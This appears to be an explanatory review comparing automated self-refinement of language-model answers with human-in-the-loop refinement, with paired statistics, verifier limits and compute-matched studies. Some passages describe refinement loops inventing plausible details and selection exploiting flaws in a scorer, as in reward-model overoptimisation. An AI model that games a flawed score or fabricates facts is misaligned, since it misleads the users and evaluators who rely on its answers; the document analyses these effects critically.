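# When human input improves on automated refinement of model outputs: paired comparisons and the limits of added compute

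## Two ways to revise a model's answer

The first draft from a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is often not its best. There are two broad ways to improve a draft without retraining the model. In automated refinement, the model or a second model criticises and rewrites the answer without human input. In human-in-the-loop refinement, a person supplies facts, criticism, choices or approval between drafts. A person's time usually costs much more than extra model calls, so it matters what the person adds.

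A job applicant practising for the interview question "tell me about a conflict at work" might first answer, "A colleague and I disagreed about a deadline. I talked to him and we sorted it out." *Context Over Compute* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can revise such an answer automatically or with the applicant's help. Both versions start from a model's evaluation of the answer. In the automated version, the model reasons through the weaknesses, writes a better answer and rates it, repeating these steps until the rating reaches "Strong Hire" or five rounds have passed. In the human version, the system asks the applicant probing questions based on the evaluation and works her replies into a new answer, which the model then rates.

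An evaluation of the answer about the deadline would probably include questions about what was at stake, what the applicant did and how it ended. The automated loop can answer them only by inventing details, perhaps a product launch, a compromise schedule and delivery two weeks early. The applicant might reply that the quarrel was over a payroll update, that she moved the testing to a weekend, and that the update went out three days late but without errors. Both new answers are specific, and a rater who sees only the text cannot tell which events happened. Zhu and colleagues list fabricated detail as one weakness of using the automated approach to train candidates.

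### The automated loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the automated loop its early standard form. It uses one model with three prompts. The first asks for a draft in response to the user's input. The second shows the model the input and the draft and asks for feedback. This prompt includes examples of feedback that point to a particular phrase and propose a particular change, such as replacing a slow loop with the formula n(n+1)/2 in a coding task. The third asks the model to rewrite the draft using the feedback. Each later rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes. The loop ends when the feedback contains a stop signal or after a set number of rounds, at most four in these experiments. Self-Refine also scores each draft when quality has several aspects and a rewrite may improve one while harming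 another.

Such a loop is closed if nothing enters it from outside, such as new facts, test results, retrieved pages or human replies. Self-Refine's closed loop still raised scores by an average of about 20 percentage points over a single draft, across seven tasks and three OpenAI models of the time. The gains were very uneven. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45, but on school mathematics problems it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. A missing concept is easier to spot on a second reading than a wrong step in a calculation, which can look correct. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. These models are more than three years old, so the sizes of the gains are not a reliable guide to what current models would gain.

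*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) places Self-Refine among the methods that use more computation when a model answers, rather than during training. Added compute here means extra model calls, samples, rounds or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) used on the same task. It can be used to rewrite an answer or for repeated sampling, which draws several independent answers and selects one.

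According to *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026), the most common rule is to stop a refinement loop after a fixed number of rounds, although each round brings less improvement than the last while total compute grows roughly linearly. In Self-Refine, for example, the average score for writing sentences with required concepts rose from 29.0 to 40.3, then 46.7, then 49.7. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests stopping once successive drafts barely differ for several rounds, but a draft can stop changing and still be wrong.

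More rounds can also make answers worse. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) models this using the probability α that a round corrects a wrong answer and the probability β that it spoils a right one. If a share Q of the answers is correct before a round that revises every answer, the share afterwards is Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.1, one round raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, but lowers it from 90% to 84%. Further rounds move both towards 75%. Under these assumptions, the same loop helps a model that starts below 75% and hurts one that starts above it, which is a reason to be wary of general claims that refinement works.

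### What a person can add

A person who joins the loop may supply missing facts. The applicant knows that the quarrel was about payroll, which the model could not discover by rewriting its answer. Context here means facts that bear on the task but are missing from the prompt, such as what the user did, wants or knows. A program could also supply context without a person in the loop, for example by giving the model the applicant's old project notes if they were on file.

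She may instead point out an error, for example that the answer never says what she herself did. The model could in principle make this criticism itself, since it requires only the draft. But when a model's revision fails, bad criticism is often the cause. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics answers and traced 33% of the failures to feedback that put the error in the wrong place and 61% to feedback that proposed the wrong fix. In only 6% did the model receive good feedback and carry it out badly. The near-zero gains in mathematics also grew to more than 5 points when an outside source, which could be an answer key as well as a teacher, told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

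Or she may choose between two drafts. Her choice carries very little information, a single yes or no, but it can decide the outcome when one draft is good, the other is poor, and the model cannot rank them. Choosing a draft and finding errors are both forms of judgement, as distinct from supplying new facts. Judgement and new facts are easily mixed in conversation. For example, "No, it was payroll" both corrects an error and supplies a fact.

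Finally, a person may have the authority to approve the answer. Approval determines whether the answer goes out and who is responsible for it, but doesn't necessarily change the text. If the applicant signs off on the invented product launch, the text is no better, and she now has a false story to defend in the interview.

The term "human-in-the-loop" covers all of this. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that computer scientists apply it both to an annotator who labels training examples on request from a learning system and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. They would reserve it for processes that can produce no output without the person. Under that definition, a required sign-off is a "gate", while a power of veto is a "switch" because the process continues if the person does nothing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents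 Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action; and machine learning, where human responses become training data. They also describe approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated approval requests stop attending to what they approve. Such users still operate the gate but may contribute neither facts nor judgement.

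A finding that the human-in-the-loop version did better does not show what the human did. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the applicant supplies facts, while the model finds the weaknesses, frames the questions and rates the result. We can therefore learn something about context from their comparison, but very little about human judgement.

For each study, we ask how much human input changes the result on the same item, given a stated amount of human time and number of model calls, and which of the person's contributions accounts for the change. The person's time has to be counted because a fair alternative to ten minutes of an applicant's time may be many more drafts from the model. Separating the contributions requires suitable controls, such as an automated loop that receives the applicant's facts as plain text.

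### Measuring the difference

In a paired comparison both methods revise the same items, and each item serves as its own control. Suppose that five interview answers receive these made-up scores out of 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated refinement | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Human-in-the-loop refinement | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Paired difference | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

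The mean difference is 1 point, but five other answers would have given a different figure. The standard error estimates how much the mean difference would vary between sets of five answers. It equals the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items, here 0.71/√5, or 0.32. A 95% confidence interval extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the mean, and such intervals contain the true difference about 95 times in 100. The multiple is 1.96 when there are many items but 2.78 when there are only five, so the interval here runs from 0.12 to 1.88.

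The paired t-test puts the same information in another form. It divides the mean difference by its standard error, which gives t = 3.16, and converts the result to a p-value of about 0.03. This is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two methods were equally good on average. A large p-value would not show that the methods are equal, since a wide interval around zero is also consistent with a real difference in either direction.

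An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from ten unrelated answers would get a standard error of 1.34 and an interval from −2.1 to 4.1, which is too wide to show which method is better. Answer A is poor and answer E is good whichever method revises them, and subtracting item by item removes that shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that pairing helps more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated. If both sets are equally spread out and their correlation is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, likewise prefers intervals on differences for small evaluations.

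Models give different answers on different runs. Pairing does not remove this randomness, but averaging over several runs reduces it. Neither pairing nor averaging corrects for a biased rater. Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Arawjo found that running significance tests directly on the judge's scores produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with human raters.

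When outcomes are pass or fail, only the discordant pairs, the items on which one method succeeds and the other fails, help show which method is better. If the methods were equally good, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. For initially weak answers, Zhu and colleagues report four discordant pairs, all favouring the human version. The probability of that split is 1/16, or 0.0625, and counting the equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles it to 0.125. If all the discordant pairs favour the same method, it takes six to bring the two-sided p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

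Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. Over 9,595 scenarios in which the two methods were equally good, its false alarm rate averaged only 2.0%, though it was set to allow up to 5%. They prefer a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. Its false alarm rate averaged 3.5% and never went above 5%. For a 4–0 split it gives 0.0625, the same as the one-sided exact test, so a reader who sees that figure has to check which test produced it.

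When researchers select weak answers for improvement, the scores can also rise even if nobody revises them. *Regression to the mean* (2005) describes the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by measurements nearer the average. This tendency grows with measurement error and with selection on the first score. For example, if every answer in a batch deserves a 6 and a rater gives each one a 5 or a 7 with equal chance, the answers that got a 5 will average 6 when rated again, a one-point gain without any revision. The statistician Martin Bland shows the same effect in a trial of borage oil for eczema. Patients joined when their symptoms were bad, and their average scores then fell whether they received the oil or a placebo.

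In a paired design, both methods start from the same selected answers, so both should pick up the same spurious point. Subtracting one result from the other removes it, but the gain reported for either method alone remains inflated.

The protection fails if one method has more chances at a lucky score. Suppose an automated loop re-rates an unchanged answer from that batch up to five times and stops at the first 7. It will end with a 7 in 31 of 32 cases, while a method with a single rating will get a 7 half the time. A loop that stops on its own high score therefore needs a new final rating from a rater that played no part in deciding when to stop.

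## What extra computation can and cannot supply

An automated refinement loop that stops when it gives its own draft a high score may keep a bad draft. The loop may also lack a fact that the answer needs, or have the fact and fail to use it. These limits are separate, and removing one may not help with the others.

### Facts that never enter the loop

Suppose the job applicant's quarrel was about one of four projects, and neither her prompt nor the model's training makes any of them more likely than the others. A closed loop writes each draft from the prompt, the model, some random numbers and any earlier drafts. None of these indicates which project the quarrel was about, so if each draft names one of the four, the first and the hundredth will each be right 25% of the time. If the system instead asks the applicant, and her reply is right 90% of the time, a draft that follows the reply will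 be right 90% of the time.

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, I(X; Y), is the average number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. If Y depends on X only through Z, then I(X; Y) cannot exceed I(X; Z). Here X is the project, Z is the prompt together with the model, and Y is the whole series of drafts. The prompt and the model contain no information about the project, so the drafts contain none either. The applicant's reply carries about 1.4 of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four projects, if her mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the same inequality to models that retrain on data they have generated, and notes that its assumption fails when the models also use outside data or checks against the truth.

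Repeated sampling does not solve this problem, because a closed loop has no way to tell which drafts have the right project. At least one of ten independent drafts will have it 94% of the time, but the draft the loop selects will still be right only 25% of the time.

In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information as the expected payoff of the best decision with the information, minus the expected payoff of the best decision without it. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing. If the applicant's reply raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 90%, it is worth 10 × (0.90 − 0.25), or 6.5 points, before we subtract the value of her time. The reply's value also depends on what the model could have guessed without it. If general knowledge made one project 95% likely, an equally reliable reply would be worth nothing, because that project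 would still be the most likely even if she named another.

### When more rounds can still help

The inequality limits what a loop can add to the prompt and the model, but the loop can still make better use of them. The solution to a sudoku, for example, follows from the grid, and a perfect reasoner would find it. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) overlooks this in claiming that even a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from revising its own answers, though the claim is true of the applicant's project. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes more usefully between more computation, which can bring out consequences already implicit in the data, and observation or an independent check, which can add to the data.

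*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains self-improvement as "sharpening", in which a system draws many responses and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Finding the model's most probable response directly is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody knows a fast general method, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. In tests on seven models and six tasks, sharpening with 50 responses per question often beat the standard method of taking the likeliest token at each step. The selection added no new information but brought out knowledge that a single pass had missed.

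A second pass can also catch something the first draft missed. If the applicant's prompt mentions payroll in its third paragraph and the draft ignores it, the prompt already contains the information needed to fix the omission. Self-Refine's large gains on writing sentences that include required concepts probably came from fixing such omissions, since the prompt listed every concept.

A model can use general knowledge to make a reasonable guess about a fact that the prompt leaves out, for example that a hospital nurse works shifts. Its best strategy is to choose the most likely value every time, so if 70% of such applicants work shifts, the guess will be right 70% of the time. Further rounds may help the model settle on that value but cannot raise its accuracy above 70%.

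The argument also fails if the loop can search, run code or question the user, because the loop is then no longer closed. But a tool supplies a missing fact only if its output depends on that fact. For example, running a program can show that it crashes but not what the applicant quarrelled about.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that missing information could explain a much wider range of failures. They asked five language models and a group of crowdworkers to answer questions and then revise their answers without any new facts. In one task, participants saw an answer to a mathematics problem and had to pick which of four rationales led to it. On the second attempt, average human accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while four of the models did slightly worse and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, improved only from 94.8% to 95.3%. They report the same pattern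 for two newer models from the GPT-5 series.

Tao and colleagues conclude that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer without external information. Their own human results are evidence against this, because the crowdworkers improved under the same conditions and the right choice followed from the question. However, the study's agreement statistics pool people's revisions of their own answers with their revisions of other people's. If the accuracy figures do the same, some of the human gain may have come from seeing another person's answer. The models still had all the information they needed and did not improve, so something other than missing information limited them on this task.

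### Choosing among the drafts

When a model can solve a problem some of the time, repeated sampling will often produce at least one right answer. If each draft is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N drafts is right, called the coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.2, coverage is 20% for one draft, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty.

But the user receives one answer, and a verifier has to pick it. Suppose that the verifier accepts right answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. An accepted answer is then right with probability

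ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.2, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this is 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The number of drafts does not appear in the formula.

More drafts make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the accuracy of a system that submits a random accepted draft and fails if there is none. In this example, the verifier accepts 26% of drafts, and 69% of accepted drafts are right, so the chance of submitting a right answer with N drafts is 0.69 × (1 − 0.74^N).

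| Number of drafts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one draft is right | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| The submitted draft is right | 18% | 54% | 66% | 69% | 69% |

After twenty drafts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the verifier. Making it accept every correct answer would raise the maximum success rate only to 71%, but cutting its false acceptances from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%.

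*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of a model's answers after a verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. In the example, accepted answers are right 69% of the time and unfiltered answers 20%, so the gap is 49 points. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero. The gap is zero for the applicant's project because nothing in a closed loop makes the verifier more likely to accept the right project than any of the other three.

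Song and colleagues measured the gap, meaning the accuracy gained by filtering, for models that checked their own answers. On trivia questions, it stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, although the largest answered 41% correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from about 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. Checking a sudoku grid is easier than filling one in, but the smaller models apparently could not check it reliably either.

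Models can also be better at recognising facts than at producing them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct statement before they could produce it, so for a time self-checking could in principle have improved their answers. With too little training data, they could do neither. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern on real records, with old lottery numbers among the hardest to recall or recognise. The applicant's quarrel is an extreme case, because the training data presumably contain nothing about it. The researchers also changed some of the invented facts and trained the open models on the new versions. These models then gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, so a model that checks its own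 work may let outdated answers through.

#### Hard tasks and wrong acceptances

Accepted answers can get worse on average as the number of drafts grows. Suppose p is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.02 for the other half, with the same verifier as before. With one draft per task, 76% of accepted answers are right, mostly because the verifier accepts few answers to the hard tasks. With unlimited drafts, it eventually accepts an answer for every task, and only 53% of those answers are right. If an accepted answer scores 1 when right and −1 when wrong, the average score per task is 0.16 with one draft, peaks at 0.24 with three and falls to 0.06 with unlimited drafts.

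Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in real code. They sampled 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were actually correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though generating programs carried no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong program was high enough, it was better not to try at all. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

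False acceptance can mean the share of passing programs that are wrong or the share of wrong programs that pass. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs from stronger models were less often wrong. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because strong models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every right program. A model that writes a right program 20% of the time (p = 0.2) and whose wrong programs pass 5% of the time (f = 0.05) then has a ceiling of 83%, while a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has a ceiling of 97%.

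#### When judges share mistakes

Extra compute can also go into checking each draft several times. If three judges each have s = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and make independent mistakes, a majority vote accepts 97.2% of right answers and 2.8% of wrong ones. With p = 0.2, this raises the ceiling from 69% to 90%. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 69%.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics questions and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges. A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, accepted 5.2% more wrong answers and 2.6% more right ones than a single call. Voting lowers the ceiling on a task whenever it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, as it did on 61% of the mathematics tasks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions,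 the vote accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, and the average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%. Because the effect of adding automated judgments varies this much, it has to be measured for each kind of task.

### Selecting for a flawed score

Many systems keep the highest-scoring draft instead of choosing among those that reach a pass mark. This can do more harm, because drafts that exploit a flaw in the scorer may score highest.

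Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied the problem using reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. A large reward model stood in for the human raters, and its scores were treated as the true scores. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. As selection became stronger, the true score of the selected answers rose and then fell.

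"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the model's usual one. For the best of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true score follows d(α − βd), where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000.

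Part of the problem is regression to the mean. If a score is the sum of true quality and independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gain in true quality is the gain in score multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real. Such noise does not turn the gain into a loss, so a fall in true quality needs another explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or a flaw that the search exploits. For example, if a scorer rewards concrete detail, an invented product launch will raise the score, and a longer search will find more such inventions.

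Better feedback can push the peak further out, but there is a limit to what a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper bound on the gain from selection when the only evidence about quality is M comparisons between pairs of answers. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and every answer in the comparisons is relevant to the task, the gain over an uninformed choice is at most

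σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2M)}),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. The comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and no selection based on them can be expected to beat the best of those answers. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2M), stronger selection no longer raises the bound and only more comparisons do. They do so very slowly. Doubling the bound set by 100 comparisons would take about 800 million. The square-root-of-log pattern fitted Aouad and colleagues' experiments well, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences there, so we don't know how closely human feedback would follow it.

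### Help that the model cannot use

New facts and sound criticism improve a draft only if the model can act on them. Suppose the applicant's reply is right 90% of the time, but the model follows it in only half its drafts and guesses among the four projects in the other half. The drafts will be right 57.5% of the time. Asking her again may not help, because the model may still fail to follow her answer.

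Tao and colleagues told models whether their first choice of rationale was right. A model that had chosen wrongly could guess among the other three, which would correct 33% of its errors. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. GPT-4o was at chance with 33%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 37% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 41%. For Mistral Large, guessing after each error would have raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, but the model reached only 78%.

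A failure to notice errors does not fully explain such results. Even without being told which answers were wrong, the models had revised wrong answers on this task roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. They could often tell where a change was needed but could not make the right one. The feedback still had some value, because models that were told their answer was right kept it at least 97% of the time, which accounted for much of the weaker models' gain.

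These models are old, and a stronger model may make much better use of the same hint. But the limit applies even when the person is well informed. An agent with the same weakness can gain nothing from human input, and in a comparison it would look as if the person had nothing to contribute.

### Which ceilings need a person

Of the three ceilings, only missing information can strictly require a person, and only when no one has recorded the fact. The applicant may be the only one who remembers how the quarrel ended or knows which version of the story she is willing to tell. If the fact is in her project notes, a search tool can supply it. Even when she is the only source, she could write the facts into the prompt and let the loop run without her.

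The formula for selection is the same whether the verifier is a person or a program. Suppose someone reviews the accepted drafts in the earlier example, and she also accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If her mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, the share of right answers among drafts that pass both rises from 69% to 95%. Another automated judge with the same error rates and equally independent mistakes would do as well. For a formal mathematical proof, a proof checker would do better than either, since it does not accept invalid proofs. The case for human judgement is stronger when the available automated judges miss the same errors, or when a good answer means one that a particular person prefers. That person's preference is then also a missing fact, and they may not know it until they see the drafts.

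A person can overcome the limits of the model's capability by breaking the task into steps, giving a correction precise enough for the model to copy, or rewriting the answer herself. If she rewrites the answer, the result may be excellent, but the improvement reflects her writing more than the model's ability to use her advice. A calculator or a stronger model can sometimes overcome the same limits.

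## Automated refinement measured at equal cost

Three rounds of automated refinement take seven model calls: one for the draft, three for critiques and three for rewrites. The same seven calls could instead produce seven independent answers. If the refined answer is better than the first draft, the critiques may have helped, or any other use of seven calls might have done as well. We need to know what automation can do with the same number of calls before we can judge what a person adds.

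Another flaw, common in early studies of self-correction, was using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Many of the reported gains came from systems that did this. They revised only wrong answers, so they could never spoil a right one. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often made their answers to reasoning problems worse when they had no outside sign of whether the first answer was right.

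### Refinement against repeated sampling

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, hid the correct answers from every method and also matched their costs. He tested three open models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 school word problems from a set called GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500. There were seven methods:

- a single answer with step-by-step reasoning
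- a single answer after writing a plan
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of critique and rewriting
- Reflexion, which asks the model whether its answer is correct and, if it says no, has it reflect on the mistake and try again
- a forced version of Reflexion that always makes three retries
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks one of its own eight answers
- a debate, in which three copies of the model read one another's solutions, revise their own and vote

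Only four of these ran on the 7B model, which makes 36 comparisons in all.

The baseline was repeated sampling with a majority vote, which returns the most common of several independent answers. Mirzaei generated 16 answers to each question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them to estimate the vote's accuracy at different token counts. He then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. On MATH-500, for example, Self-Refine with the 7B model generated 2,627 tokens per question, including critiques, about as many as 4.9 independent answers. A majority vote using that many tokens would be right 73.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for Self-Refine.

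Mirzaei resampled the 150 questions 10,000 times to get a 95% interval for each difference. In this example the interval ran from −11.1 to −2.0. Testing many methods at once makes false positives more likely, so he also used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. The table gives the differences for the three methods in which the model inspects its own output. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant after correction within that column's setting.

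| Points above or below a vote at equal cost | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH-500 | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH-500 | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion, forced | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-eight, model picks | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was significantly better than the vote in any setting. The ten significant deficits are all in this table, but only two remain significant after correction for all 36 comparisons, so the individual results are weaker evidence than the consistent direction. Self-Refine fell behind the vote because its three rounds of critique gained nothing over a single step-by-step answer. It scored exactly the same as that answer in five of the six settings and 2.6 points lower in the sixth, while a vote using the same number of tokens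 would have gained 2 to 6 points.

Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test because we can compare the model's pick with a majority vote over the same eight answers. The vote did better in all six settings, by 8.0 and 11.3 points for the 1.5B model, 5.3 and 17.3 for the 3B model, and 2.0 and 1.3 for the 7B model. Some of the gap came from position bias, since the 1.5B model picked the first answer about three-quarters of the time, and a better prompt might have helped.

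The 7B model's pick differed from the vote on 32 of 300 questions. On 11 of these, exactly one of the two was correct, the vote on 8 and the model on 3. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.23, so the 7B result is inconclusive. Mirzaei argues that the gap narrowed because the larger model agreed with the vote more often, not because it was right when it disagreed. He predicts that larger models will not overtake the vote, but 11 questions are too few to support much of a prediction.

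The MATH-500 results also depend on how one treats unfinished answers. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off many long solutions before the final answer, which hurts a method that relies on one answer more than it hurts a vote. On the 109 questions where every attempt with the 7B model ended in a readable answer, best-of-eight scored 2.7 points higher than the equal-cost vote, with a corrected p-value of 0.024. These questions were probably easier than average, so neither analysis settles which method is better.

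*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its method samples eight answers, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then takes a majority vote. With a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, the method scored 58.0% on MATH-500, against 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined answers. But it takes 104 model calls and the plain vote takes eight, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better with the same number of calls. Removing the critiques lowered the method's score only to 55.6%.

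Training can make self-checking worth the extra compute. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *SVR*, trained a 2B model to mark its answer as correct or incorrect after each attempt and output a confidence level. Their system stops once the model marks an answer correct with enough confidence, which took three attempts on average. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, it matched a majority vote over ten answers from a model with more standard training, using about half as many tokens. The system needs correct answers for training, though not in use, so the method is limited to tasks with plenty of checked answers.

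### What newer models do

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models from 2025 and 2026 to revise their answers once without outside feedback. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark, though by very different amounts. These results are better than those from 2023.

The largest gains came on a logic task in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. One revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35% to 65% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems. A proposed solution to this task is much easier to check than to find. But a short program could check it without error, so self-correction may not be the best automated method even here.

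On expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, revision raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of the questions and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%. It therefore fixed 16% of its wrong answers (α in the earlier formula) and lost 27% of its right ones (β). If those rates stayed the same, accuracy would level off at about 37% with further rounds. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after revision in the word game Codenames, where it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns.

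Stav and colleagues compared each revised answer with the first draft, which took only half or a third as many calls. Their results show that newer models can improve their own answers, but they don't show that revising is better than sampling again.

*ATLAS* (Qin, Cao and Xie, 2026) compared a single answer, Self-Refine and a majority vote over eight answers, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, a single answer and the vote both scored 83.3%, while Self-Refine scored 82.8%, one fewer correct answer. On BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles, a single answer scored 19.6%, Self-Refine 21.4% and the vote 23.2%. Self-Refine usually stopped early and generated fewer answers than the vote, so these figures don't show which is better at equal cost.

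They also bear on Mirzaei's prediction about larger models. When Sonnet 4.6 read eight answers and wrote a final one, it scored 77.16% on GPQA-Diamond, well below the vote. However, that score is not possible on 198 questions, so the two results may not cover the same set. In Qin and colleagues' own system, ATLAS, a controlling model reads independent answers one at a time and decides whether to request another. ATLAS scored 85.9% with about two answers per question, answering five more questions correctly than the vote did with eight. The margin is small, but it suggests that a strong model can sometimes judge answers better than a vote.

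### Rounds that never run

Self-Refine usually stopped early in that study because its critic could end the loop by accepting a draft. The limit was eight iterations, but on three of the four benchmarks the average was between 1.05 and 1.68, where 1 means the critic accepted the first draft. The limit alone therefore greatly overstates how much refinement took place.

Qin and colleagues also ran a version of Self-Refine designed to continue for more rounds. On 100 questions from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a single answer scored 48%, ordinary Self-Refine 53% and the longer version 58%. On GPQA-Diamond the longer version scored 85.4%, about two points above the vote, but on BabyVision it did slightly worse than ordinary Self-Refine. The critic in the longer version was also told to form its own view before returning to the draft, answer five probing questions and withhold approval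 until there were at least three drafts. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the extra rounds and how much from the more sceptical critic.

In an extreme case reported by Mirzaei, Reflexion never retried because the 1.5B model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Reflexion compared well with repeated sampling given the same compute because it was in effect a single answer. When Mirzaei forced the retries, it scored 5 to 9 points below the vote. With the 3B model, Reflexion retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions, so the amount of refinement can vary considerably with the model and task. A study that compares a person with "five rounds" of automated refinement therefore has to report how many rounds actually ran.

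### Feedback from running the code

An automated loop can also get outside information without a person. In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) gave small models the results of running their own programs. Llama 3.2, with 3B parameters, solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval programming problems in one attempt. When a system ran each program against tests and sent any error message back for up to three repairs, the average rose to 94.0. On a second benchmark of 427 problems, it rose from 255.8 to 286.2. These are averages over five runs, and McAndrews notes that single-run scores had been 5 to 8 problems higher on HumanEval.

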